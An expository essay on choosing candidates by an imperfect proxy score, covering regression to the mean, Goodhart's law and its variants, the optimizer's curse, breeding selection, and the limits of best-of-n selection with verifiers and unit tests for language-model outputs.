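# Selecting by an Imperfect Proxy: Diminishing Returns and Limits on Quality

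## What it means to select by a proxy

Selecting by a proxy means choosing among candidates using a measurement that only partly tracks what the chooser wants. Examples include university admissions, drug compound screening, dairy cattle breeding and the award of research grants. Another is software that draws several answers from a language model and keeps the one with the best rating. People rely more on the measurement when they have more candidates to choose from.

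An employer has one vacancy and n applicants. She wants good work over the coming years but cannot observe it when she decides. Instead she has a written test whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with later job performance. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect, increasing straight-line relation, and 0 would mean no straight-line relation.) Job performance is the *quality*, V. The test result, converted into units of job performance so that the two can be compared, is the *proxy* or *score*, U. The difference between them, X = U − V, is the *error*, which can come from a lucky guess, a good night's sleep, or a knack for written tests that has no use on the job.

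The *validity* of the test is the correlation r between score and quality across all applicants, before the employer has hired anyone. *Selection strength* is how selective she is, measured either by the number n of applicants per vacancy or by the fraction she keeps. For example, if she hires one of twenty applicants, she keeps 5%. If she hires the top scorer, she is doing *best-of-n* selection. With n = 1, the test has no influence and she gets, on average, an average applicant. The main question is how the expected quality of the person she hires changes as n grows.

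### Regression toward the mean

Suppose for now that the error is unrelated to quality. A correlation of 0.5 between score and quality then implies that the error's variance (the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread) is three times that of quality. We can reproduce this ratio by having each applicant toss four coins, counting each as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. One coin is the applicant's quality, the other three are the error, and the score is the sum of all four.

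| Score U | Share of applicants | Average quality V | Average error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1/16 | −1 | −3 |
| −2 | 4/16 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 6/16 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 4/16 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| +4 | 1/16 | +1 | +3 |

High scorers are both better and luckier than average. Three of the four coins are luck, so on average luck accounts for three quarters of a high score. The standard deviation is 2 for the score and 1 for quality, so applicants who score two standard deviations above the mean are on average one standard deviation above it in quality, and those who score one above are on average half a standard deviation above it in quality. If everyone who scored +4 takes the test again, their quality coins stay the same, the three error coins are flipped again and average zero, and the group's mean score falls from 4 to 1.

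This is *regression toward the mean*. When a measurement contains chance, people with extreme results on it tend to be less extreme on a second measurement and in the trait being measured. Francis Galton described the effect in the 1880s using human heights. The children of unusually tall parents were also tall, but on average only about two-thirds as far from the population mean as their parents. The effect also runs backwards in time, since people who score highest on a second test did worse, on average, on the first, so it doesn't require anything to lower people's performance between tests. An employer may mistakenly blame complacency or bad training when her new hires' work falls short of their test scores, although she could have expected a shortfall from choosing people with high scores.

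Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality. Suppose the employer shortlists everyone with a score of +2 or more. Within the shortlist the correlation is 0.25, half of what it was among all applicants, although the test is the same and nobody has cheated. It falls because excluding the low scorers removes most of the variation in scores. Validity is therefore defined over all candidates before selection. An employer who estimates it only from the people she hired will usually underestimate it.

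### Light and heavy tails

The coins can add at most 3 to anyone's score. Real errors often have no such limit, in which case it matters how quickly large errors become rare. Under exponential decay, each additional unit of size reduces the number of cases by the same factor. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

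Adult height is light-tailed. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 2.72 metres, only about 1.6 times an ordinary height. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, fewer than one in a hundred of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are more than five above it. Wealth is heavy-tailed, and the richest people own more than a million times as much as a typical household. In the standard model of large fortunes, the number of people above a threshold shrinks by the same factor each time the threshold doubles, so the proportion of people with over 100 million who have over 200 million is the same as the proportion of people with over one million who have over two million.

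Light-tailed and heavy-tailed quantities behave differently when added. If two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are almost certainly very tall. If two strangers have a combined fortune of 200 million, most of it probably belongs to one of them. A score is the sum of quality and error. When both have light tails, like those of a bell curve, an exceptional score generally comes partly from quality and partly from error. When the error has heavy tails, as in a marking system that occasionally misplaces a decimal point, it can account for nearly all of an exceptional score.

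### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an adviser in 1968, and around 1970 he and his colleagues found a fairly stable statistical relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one reason to lift its direct limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits and was the Bank's preferred measure. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) attributes much of the breakdown to the reform itself. Once banks could compete freely for deposits, they bid interest rates up so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Broad money grew far faster than incomes could explain. His critics blamed loose policy instead, but the relation for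 narrow money held up through the same period. Goodhart also noticed that in other developed countries, the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had picked as its indicator.

Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a jocular footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes it as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Goodhart recalls that he distrusted rigid rules for money growth but saw some use in publishing a forecast as a guide, so he was not objecting to targets as such.

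The wording most people know came later, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability the year before. One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which separates students less well the more everybody expects to get one.

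Strathern's sentence is too strong as a general law, because a proxy can become less informative under selection and still be well worth using. On the employer's shortlist, the correlation fell by half, yet hiring a +4 over a +2 was still the right choice. Goodhart's own sentence is more cautious ("will tend to"), but it comes from a case with no selection among fixed candidates. The Bank changed the rules, and the banks changed their behaviour in response.

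### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four variants by the cause of the collapse.

The coin game is an example of *regressional* Goodhart. Selecting by any imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, so the winner's quality falls predictably short of the winner's score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct the estimate. That correction helps less with the choice, because when every applicant takes the same equally reliable test, lowering all the scores in proportion leaves the same person on top.

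*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height helps basketball players within the usual range of heights, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The selector may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line to a relation that curves outside the observed range. Or the relation itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

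In *causal* Goodhart, the selector intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If the employer sends all her applicants on a course in test technique, their scores rise without any improvement in job performance. Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the label to a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Suppose long answers tend to be good only because informative writers produce both length and quality. The reward model may then learn to reward length, and selecting by it yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal, because nobody has intervened. In their scheme, it is a selector's mistake about causes that results in a worse case of regressional or extremal Goodhart.

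*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other agents, such as people, whose goals differ from the selector's and whose actions cause the collapse. An everyday example is applicants who learn which test the employer uses and buy the practice papers.

The variants often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. His broad-money episode seems partly causal, because the Bank's reform changed the deposit market, and partly adversarial, because banks and borrowers then pursued their own profit.

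### Three shapes

All of this determines how the expected quality of the employer's hire changes with the number of applicants. Plotted as a curve, this relationship can take three shapes.

As n grows, expected quality may rise without limit but ever more slowly, so that the hundredth applicant adds much less than the tenth. It may level off below a *ceiling*, a level it cannot exceed however large n gets, as long as the test and the source of applicants stay the same. Or it may rise to a peak and then fall, so that an employer with a thousand applicants hires worse people than she would have hired from fifty. *Overoptimisation* is selection so hard that it pushes quality down while the score keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless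 for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which of the two applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

The employer cannot tell from the scores which curve she is on, because the winner's expected score does not fall as n grows on any of them. She cannot tell from the validity either, because a correlation mostly describes the ordinary applicants who make up most of the pool, whereas best-of-n selection with a large n picks from the very top scorers. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, except that one applicant in a thousand has seen the answers, scores five standard deviations above the mean and does average work. These applicants lower the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.49, but the employer's risk of hiring one rises from about 1% with ten applicants to over 99% with 5,000.

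Which of the shapes occurs depends on the distribution of the error, especially its tail, and on whether the error varies with quality or with the applicants' behaviour. A test may be accurate for middling applicants but erratic for the best or the worst, and then calculations that treat error as independent noise can be badly wrong. If applicants prepare for the test because it decides who gets the job, they change the error, and a correlation that the employer measured before they began to prepare may not hold for them.

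## Why each further candidate adds less

The easiest case to work out in full is one where quality and error both follow bell curves and the error is unrelated to quality. This is a reasonable first guess for the employer's test, because job performance and luck in a test each have many small causes, and sums of many small influences tend toward a bell curve. Under these assumptions, each further candidate raises the expected quality of the winner, but by less than the one before.

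### The normal model

We measure quality V and error X from their averages, so both have mean zero. The score U = V + X also follows a bell curve, and its variance is the sum of their variances. We can find the expected quality of the top scorer in three steps.

The validity r determines how widely scores spread compared with quality. Because X is unrelated to V, the covariance of U with V is just the variance of V. Dividing this by the standard deviations of U and V gives r = SD(V) / SD(U). At r = 0.5, scores spread twice as widely as quality.

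A score u can split into quality and error in many ways. If both are normally distributed, the most likely split divides u in proportion to their variances, and the average split is the same. Quality's share of the variance is Var(V) / Var(U) = r², so someone with score u has an expected quality of r²u. At r = 0.5, expected quality is a quarter of the score, as in the four-coin example.

Finally, let m(n) be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The top score among n applicants averages m(n) × SD(U). Multiplying by r² and using SD(U) = SD(V) / r gives

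expected quality of the winner = r × SD(V) × m(n).

The table shows the result for r = 0.5, in standard deviations of quality.

| Candidates n | m(n) | Winner's expected quality | Winner's expected score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 3.08 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 5.02 | 3.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 6.48 | 4.86 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 7.70 | 5.78 |

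Going from one applicant to ten gains 0.77 standard deviations. The next three tenfold increases gain 0.48, 0.37 and 0.31.

An applicant changes the outcome only if she outscores everyone before her, which becomes less likely as the pool grows. The hundredth applicant has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. If she does, she beats the previous best by about 0.36 standard deviations of score on average, and at r = 0.5 half of that carries over into standard deviations of quality. Her expected contribution is therefore 0.01 × 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.0018, compared with 0.28 for the second applicant. For the ten-thousandth, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000 but the average margin is still about 0.25, so nearly all of the decline comes from the lower chance of beating the previous best.

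For large n, m(n) grows roughly as √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The number of draws above a height t is roughly n × exp(−t²/2), and the largest draw should lie near the height where that number falls to one, t = √(2 ln n). This value is also an upper bound on m(n). For any positive t, exp(t × maximum) is at most the sum of exp(t × draw) over all the draws, and that sum averages n × exp(t²/2). Since the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, m(n) is at most (ln n)/t + t/2, which has its minimum, √(2 ln n), at t = √(2 ln n). The approximation converges slowly. In an example with 2,981 draws from Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, √(2 ln n) is 4.00, while the exact expected maximum is about 3.54.

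In this model, the employer can reach any expected quality with enough applicants, because the square root of 2 ln n grows without limit. But the number she needs rises steeply. At r = 0.5, she needs about 27 applicants for an expected quality one standard deviation above average, more than 18,000 for two, and nearly 600 million for three. (With a perfect test, she would need only three or four applicants to reach one standard deviation.) If one standard deviation of job performance is worth £10,000 to her and testing an applicant costs £20, she should stop at about ninety applicants, because testing another would cost more than the expected gain.

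The other two factors in the formula do not have diminishing returns of this kind. Doubling either the validity or the spread of quality among the applicants doubles the gain at every n. If all the applicants are equally good, no test or number of applicants will help.

### The optimizer's curse

With a thousand applicants, the winner's score averages about 6.5 and the winner's quality about 1.6. Error makes up three quarters of the score, the same share as with ten applicants, but the score is higher, so the error is larger too. The overstatement is m(n) × SD(V) × (1/r − r), which grows in proportion to the gain in quality. As the pool gets bigger, the employer hires better people, but they fall further short of what she expects if she takes the scores literally.

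Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They assume the estimates are unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of the same option would average out at its true value. Even so, a client who always takes the recommended option should expect to be disappointed.

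Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the short proof, with several examples, in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is at most the best option's true value. So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the second difference averages zero, and the first must average zero or more. This argument requires neither bell curves nor independent errors.

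The size of the disappointment depends on the options. If three options have identical true values and independent normal estimates, the disappointment averages 0.85 times the standard deviation of an estimate. With ten such options, the multiple is 1.54, which is m(10). Smith and Winkler regard identical options as in a sense the worst case, because choosing among them gains nothing and the winner's lead is entirely error.

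Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and +1, measured in standard deviations of an estimate, the paper put the expected disappointment at 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and raised the figure to 0.54, but the chance of picking the best option stayed at 73%. With true values of −3, 0 and +3, that chance is 98% and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

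Errors that all the options share do less harm, because selection cannot favour an error that every option has. For example, rival plans for developing one oil field may all rest on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but none gains on the others. Similarly, an unusually easy test raises everyone's score without changing who comes top, though it would still mislead an employer who compared this year's winner with last year's.

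The curse affects the estimate of an option's value, so a disappointed client may well have chosen the best option available. On average, she did better than if she had picked at random among options of differing value.

### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one believed about the options beforehand, using weights set by Bayes' rule. In the normal model this means multiplying each score's distance from the average by r², which statisticians call *shrinkage*. The winner among a thousand applicants, who scored 6.5, gets a corrected estimate of 1.6.

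Shrinkage applies even to good measurements. Suppose a health ministry runs randomised trials of 2,000 treatments. The true benefits follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one healthy year of life per $10,000, and each trial adds an unbiased error with the same standard deviation, so r² = 0.5. If a trial shows four years per $10,000, the ministry should expect a true benefit of two. On average, the highest of the 2,000 results will be about 4.9, and the true benefit of that treatment will be about 2.4.

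Halving the trial results is correct even though the trials are unbiased. "Unbiased" means that if the ministry ran many trials of one treatment, the results would average out to its true benefit. But the ministry knows the result and has to estimate the benefit, and there are many more mediocre treatments that could have had a lucky trial than excellent ones that had an ordinary trial. The halving applies to every result, including one picked at random, so a result of −2 should go up to −1. Picking the highest result only ensures that the number to halve is large.

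This is also why the correction still holds after selection. At each score, the corrected estimate equals the average quality of candidates with that score. The employer chooses using only the scores, so she learns nothing more about a person's quality from having chosen them.

Ben-Haim points out that the prior distributions are hard to obtain. A large pool partly solves this problem, because a selector who knows the distribution of the error can estimate the distribution of quality from the scores. If scores have a variance of 4 and the employer knows that the error has a variance of 3, quality must have a variance of 1. Gu and Koenker (2022), in *Invidious Comparisons*, develop this idea for qualities that need not follow a bell curve. When the error is normal with a known variance, Tweedie's formula gives the expected quality at score u as u plus the error variance times the slope, at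 u, of the logarithm of the density of scores. The selector can estimate that density without observing quality. Where high scores thin out fast, the slope is steeply negative and the correction is large.

The error variance is hard to estimate. The employer can test the same people twice and see how much their scores change, but this measures only the luck that varies from day to day. A lasting knack for written tests raises both scores, so retesting cannot distinguish it from quality. An employer who relies on retests alone will shrink scores too little toward the average.

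Shrinking equally reliable scores in proportion leaves the same applicant on top. Gu and Koenker prove a stronger result for equally precise measurements with normal errors. Ranking candidates by expected quality, by the probability of belonging to the true top group, or by expected quality within that group gives the same order as ranking them by raw score. They also cite Raghu Raj Bahadur's 1950 result that, when all measurements have normal errors of the same size, no rule that treats candidates impartially does better than choosing the one with the highest score. Shrinkage can change the order as well as the estimates only if some scores are noisier than others.

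### Searching among analyses

The same formula describes a problem in statistics, where the gain from selection is an unwanted bias. A researcher can often analyse a data set in many defensible ways, by including different variables or transforming them differently. Biau models a researcher who tries n analyses and reports the one that does best on some criterion, such as fit to the data. In his model, each analysis would give an unbiased estimate of the true value if it were chosen in advance. Biau shows that if the criterion has correlation r with the chance error in the estimate, the reported estimate is off by r × m(n) standard errors on average.

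This is the employer's formula with chance error in place of quality. Biau's example has 2,981 independent analyses of 100 observations each. A researcher who reports the largest estimate (r = 1) overshoots by 3.54 standard errors on average. If the researcher instead selects by a criterion that has a correlation of 0.5 with the error, the overshoot is still about 1.8 standard errors, even though the researcher wasn't trying to get a large estimate.

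Repeating the study doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. When r = 1, two teams that each collect new data and repeat the whole search will usually report very similar numbers, because the maximum of many draws varies less than a single draw does. In the example, the maximum's standard deviation is a third of that of a single analysis chosen in advance. Yet the chance that both teams settle on the same analysis is 1 in 2,981. Their numbers agree because both teams made the same selection error. It helps to apply the chosen analysis to data that played no part in choosing it. Likewise, the employer can test the winning candidate again, with a different paper, before deciding how much to expect from her.

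Ten yes-or-no decisions about how to analyze data produce 1,024 possible analyses, but many of these differ in only one or two decisions and have nearly the same error. In Biau's model of this case, the largest error averages 2.5 standard errors, roughly what a hundred independent analyses would give, whereas 1,024 independent analyses would give about 3.2. When a large pool contains many near-duplicates, the effective n is smaller than the number of candidates, which reduces both the overstatement and the gain from selection.

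### Why the top scorer is seldom the best

Among a thousand applicants, the best applicant's quality is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation r between score and quality is 0.5, the top scorer's quality averages 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. In the normal model, the top scorer is on average r times as far above the mean as the best applicant at every pool size.

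The best applicant is defined by quality alone, so her test error averages zero and her score averages 3.24, the same as her quality. But scores have a standard deviation of 2, so about fifty of the thousand applicants score higher than that. The top score averages 6.48, and to reach it she would need a positive error of nearly two standard deviations. When r = 0.5, the better of two applicants gets the higher score two times in three, but the best of a thousand gets the top score only about 4% of the time.

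The applicant with the highest score may not be the best one, because very good applicants are much rarer than merely good ones. The pool may have only one applicant with a quality above 3 but more than sixty with a quality between 1.5 and 3, and at least one of those sixty is likely to have been very lucky. On a scatter plot of score against quality, the applicants form an elliptical cloud. Its highest point, the top score, is different from its rightmost point, the top quality, unless the correlation is perfect, and the few people near one are mostly not the people near the other. This pattern is usually called "the tails come apart", after a 2014 essay by the pseudonymous Thrasymachus.

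Choosing a group instead of a single winner reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Gu and Koenker consider a selector who wants the true top tenth of a population and whose measurement error has the same spread as the true values, so that r is about 0.71. Even if she knows all the relevant distributions exactly, a person she picks has only about an even chance of belonging in the top tenth.

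The top scorer is still the employer's best choice, because that applicant has the highest expected quality. The employer is very likely to miss the best applicant, but she has no way of telling which of the others it is. Almost any imperfect test looks bad if it is judged by whether it found the very best candidate, but the same test can be well worth its cost if it is judged by average quality.

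### The slow fading of the correlation

The shortlist in the coin game showed that the correlation between score and quality falls among the people who pass a cut-off. In the normal model it keeps falling as the cut-off rises, but slowly. For r = 0.5:

| Group | Correlation of score with quality |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 0.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.15 |
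| Top 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Top one in a million | 0.11 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the limiting behaviour in their second theorem. Write α for the fraction kept. As α shrinks, the correlation within the selected group approaches

r / √(1 − r²) × 1 / √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π).

The leading term under the square root is 2 ln(1/α), where α is the fraction of candidates kept. To cut the correlation roughly in half, the selector has to go from keeping one in a hundred to keeping one in a hundred million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. By their rule of thumb, the effect is negligible as long as α stays above about exp(−r² / (2(1 − r²))), where r is the test's validity. If r = 0.95, the selector can keep as few as the top 1%. If r = 0.5, the selector can reject almost no one, since α has to stay above about 85%.

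As with the coin-game shortlist, the lower correlation is no reason to stop selecting. Each extra point of score still adds r² points of expected quality, at the top as well as in the middle. In this model, expected quality therefore rises without limit as selection gets stricter, even though the correlation falls to zero.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders have long used the same formula. A breeder who wants heavier chickens weighs the birds and keeps the heaviest as parents. She wants to select for *breeding value*, the effect of a bird's genes on the average weight of its offspring. But she can only observe the bird's own weight, which also reflects its feed, its health and gene combinations that it does not pass on intact. Breeding value is the quality V and weight is the score U.

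The breeder's equation is R = h²S. S is the selection differential, the amount by which the chosen parents' average weight exceeds the flock's average. R is the response, the amount by which the next generation's average exceeds it. The heritability h² is the share of the variance in weight that comes from differences in breeding value, which makes it r² under another name. Breeders usually keep a group, so they replace m(n) with the average standardised score of the fraction they keep, called the selection intensity i. Then S = i × SD(U), and

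R = r² × i × SD(U) = r × SD(V) × i.

Suppose weights have a standard deviation of 200 grams and a heritability of 0.25. If the breeder keeps the heaviest tenth of each sex, the selection intensity i is 1.76, so the parents are about 350 grams heavier than the average bird. Because of regression toward the mean, their chicks grow up only about 88 grams heavier than average, a quarter of the parents' advantage.

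Selection intensity has the same diminishing returns as m(n). It is 1.76 for the top 10%, 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%. But a breeder, unlike the employer, can breed new candidates from the winners. Keeping one in ten for ten generations at r = 0.5 would raise the average by 8.8 standard deviations of breeding value, if that standard deviation stayed the same. Choosing once from a pool of ten billion would raise it by only 3.2. Repeated selection achieves more because each generation starts from a higher average, and reshuffling the parents' genes produces combinations that the original flock almost certainly didn't contain.

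The standard deviation changes as selection continues, though. Favourable gene variants replace the alternatives, and once every animal carries the same variant at some position, there is no variation left to select there. Small breeding populations also lose variants by chance, including good ones. Breeders call the point at which progress stops despite continued selection a *selection limit*.

A long-running experiment on mice helps separate this loss of variation from the diminishing returns within a round. The biologist Carol Lynch and her colleagues bred house mice for the size of their cotton nests, with at least two lines selected for large nests and at least two for small ones. Nest size in the large-nest lines rose and then levelled off. Diminishing returns within a round cannot explain this plateau, because keeping the same fraction each generation should produce the same gain as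 long as r and SD(V) do not fall. When the researchers crossed two large-nest lines that had both reached their limit and continued selecting among the descendants, nest size rose again.

Most likely, each line had lost or never accumulated some useful variants that the other still carried, and the cross brought them together in one population. The small-nest lines stopped changing because they were already using almost no cotton and had little room to go lower.

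Selection can also reach a limit while plenty of variation remains. For example, genes that make an animal larger may also make it less fertile, so natural selection counteracts the breeder's selection for size. A stricter cut-off may then only leave the breeder with fewer fertile parents.

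## When quality stops rising

A breeder may reach a selection limit because her flock changes as she selects from it. Quality can also stop rising when neither the pool nor the test changes. This happens if, above some score, a higher score no longer makes a candidate more likely to be good. Adding candidates then raises the winning score but not the winner's expected quality.

In the normal model, quality never stops rising, but this is a special property of bell curves, and fairly small changes to the model remove it.

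### Errors with an exponential tail

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the test adds an error that is never negative and follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.2. The *rate* of this distribution is one divided by its mean, or 5. The first theorem of El-Mhamdi and Hoang covers this case. As the selector becomes stricter, the expected quality of what she keeps rises until she keeps only the top 20%, where it reaches about 0.81. It remains about 0.81 if she keeps only the top 1%, or even the top one in a million.

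A score of 1.5 could come from a quality of 0.9 with an error of 0.6, or from a quality of 0.5 with an error of 1.0. If the error's probability decays exponentially at rate 5, the smaller error is about 7.4 times as likely. For a score of 2.5, the same two qualities need errors of 1.6 and 2.0, and the ratio is still about 7.4 because it depends only on the difference between the errors. So all candidates who score above 1 have the same distribution of quality, whatever their exact score. Scores below 1 do carry information about quality because the error cannot be negative, so a score of 0.7 rules out any quality above 0.7.

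For a general rate λ, the density of quality v among these high scorers is proportional to exp(λv), and its average is

ceiling = 1 / (1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

The share of candidates who score above 1 is (1 − e^(−λ)) / λ. At λ = 5 these two numbers are 0.807 and 19.9%. At λ = 20, where the error averages 0.05, they are 0.95 and 5%, so a more accurate test has a higher ceiling but takes stricter selection to reach it. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang state the theorem in terms of ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of quality. Their conversion appears to give quality a variance of 1. A variable spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the rate should be √12/ε, not 1/(ε√12).)

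The selector gets close to this ceiling with only ten candidates, when the winner's expected quality is about 0.80. A pool of a thousand almost certainly contains someone with a quality above 0.99, but the winner's expected quality is still only 0.81. Each further tenfold increase in the pool adds about 0.46 to the winning score, all of which is error. A high validity does not rule out this problem, since the correlation between score and quality in this example is 0.82, far higher than the employer's 0.5.

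Expected quality can level off even when quality has no upper limit. Suppose the employer's applicants again have bell-curve quality and her test still has r = 0.5, but its errors now have an exponential upper tail. As scores rise, expected quality approaches r/√(1 − r²) ≈ 0.58 standard deviations above average. However many applicants she tests, the expected quality of the one she hires won't exceed that limit. If the errors followed a bell curve, five applicants would be enough to exceed it.

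Exponential errors only just meet the definition of light-tailed. When large errors become rare faster than exponentially, they are so improbable that high quality is the more likely explanation for a very high score. Heavy-tailed errors can make quality fall again under stricter selection, rather than just level off.

### Right and wrong answers

Many selection problems have only two levels of quality. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and a program works or it doesn't. Let V be 1 for a good candidate and 0 for a bad one, and let p be the share of good candidates in the pool. The winner's expected quality is then the probability that the winner is good, which is the *accuracy* of the selection.

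We can describe a score by the shares of good and bad candidates who pass as we lower the pass mark. At each pass mark, the *true positive rate* T is the share of good candidates who pass, and the *false positive rate* F is the share of bad ones who pass. Plotting T against F gives the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. The curve usually starts at the origin, where the pass mark is so high that nobody passes, and ends at (1, 1), where everybody does. For a worthless score, it is the diagonal between these points. The area under the curve is the probability that a random good candidate outscores a random bad one.

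Of all candidates, a share pT are good and pass, and a share (1 − p)F are bad and pass. The accuracy among those who pass is therefore pT / (pT + (1 − p)F). Stricter selection moves the pass mark up and the selector toward the origin of the curve. If the curve has slope s there, T is about sF for small F, and F cancels:

accuracy → sp / (sp + 1 − p).

The slope s is how many times as likely a good candidate is as a bad one to score at the very top. Selection can multiply the odds that the winner is good by a factor of at most s. With p = 0.2, the odds before selection are 1 to 4. A slope of 10 can raise them to 10 to 4, an accuracy of 71%, and a slope of 50 can raise them to 50 to 4, or 93%. Reaching 99% would require a slope of nearly 400.

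Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that best-of-n converges to this limit. They study language models that answer the same question several times while a *verifier* (a test, program or model that scores the answers) picks one. Their formula for finite n has a simple reading. For best-of-n to fail, one of the n answers must be wrong, which has probability 1 − p for each, and all the other n − 1 must score lower. If a wrong answer's score sits at the point F on the curve, another answer scores lower with probability ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T). A wrong answer is equally likely to sit at any F between 0 and 1, so

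accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − (1 − p) × n × ∫ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF.

For large n, ψⁿ⁻¹ is close to 0 except where F is close to 0. There, ψ is about 1 − (sp + 1 − p)F, so the integral is about 1/(n(sp + 1 − p)). The n cancels, and the failure rate approaches (1 − p)/(sp + 1 − p).

If some good candidates score higher than every bad one, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy tends to 100%. The same happens if the curve's slope is infinite at the origin, as it is when the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose bad candidates' scores have mean 0 and good ones' mean 1, both with standard deviation 1. A good candidate is then exp(t − ½) times as likely as a bad one to score t. This ratio is 4.5 at t = 2, 33 at t = 4 and 245 at t = 6, and it grows without limit. With p = 0.2, candidates at those scores are good 53%, 89% and 98% of the time. Accuracy can get arbitrarily close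 to 100%, but only one candidate in 17 million scores above 6.

Exponential errors also produce a finite slope. If the score is V plus an exponential error of rate λ, the curve starts at the origin as a straight line of slope e^λ, so a rate of 2.3 gives the slope of 10 above. As with evenly spread quality, the slope is finite because the balance of good and bad candidates stops changing above a score of 1.

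### Ties at the top

Real scores usually have a maximum. Suppose the employer's test, with r = 0.5 and bell-curve errors, is a little too easy, and the top 5% of applicants all get full marks. Once one applicant has full marks, further applicants can tie with her but not beat her. The employer has to pick among the tied applicants at random, so the expected quality of the hire is the average for the top 5%, which is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. With a harder test, about thirty applicants would have been enough to reach that quality, and more applicants would have raised it further.

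A pass/fail test is the extreme case, because all the candidates that pass are tied. A common example in software is the *unit test*, a short program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. A language model can write a program, run the tests and try again until something passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one this way.

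The researchers used two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original unit tests miss many bugs. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have far more thorough hidden tests. They accepted programs that passed the original tests and counted a program as correct if it passed the extended ones. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The share of accepted programs that were correct is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited attempts.

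This share was lower for weaker models, falling roughly linearly with single-attempt accuracy. For several models it was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, so no number of attempts would let them catch up. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. In one false positive, the program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

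Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. They may be right, but the ceiling formula predicts lower accuracy for weaker models even if their wrong programs are no more likely to pass the tests than those of stronger models. If the tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, the slope is 20. A model that is right 20% of the time then has a ceiling of 83%, so it can never match one that is right 90% of the time on the first attempt.

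Stroebl and colleagues also tested what happens when wrong answers do damage. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct program, a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a false positive, and 0 if nothing passed. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of each model's 200 attempts at each HumanEval task. Even with free computation, the best limit on attempts was often under ten. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the best limit was much higher at low penalties, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

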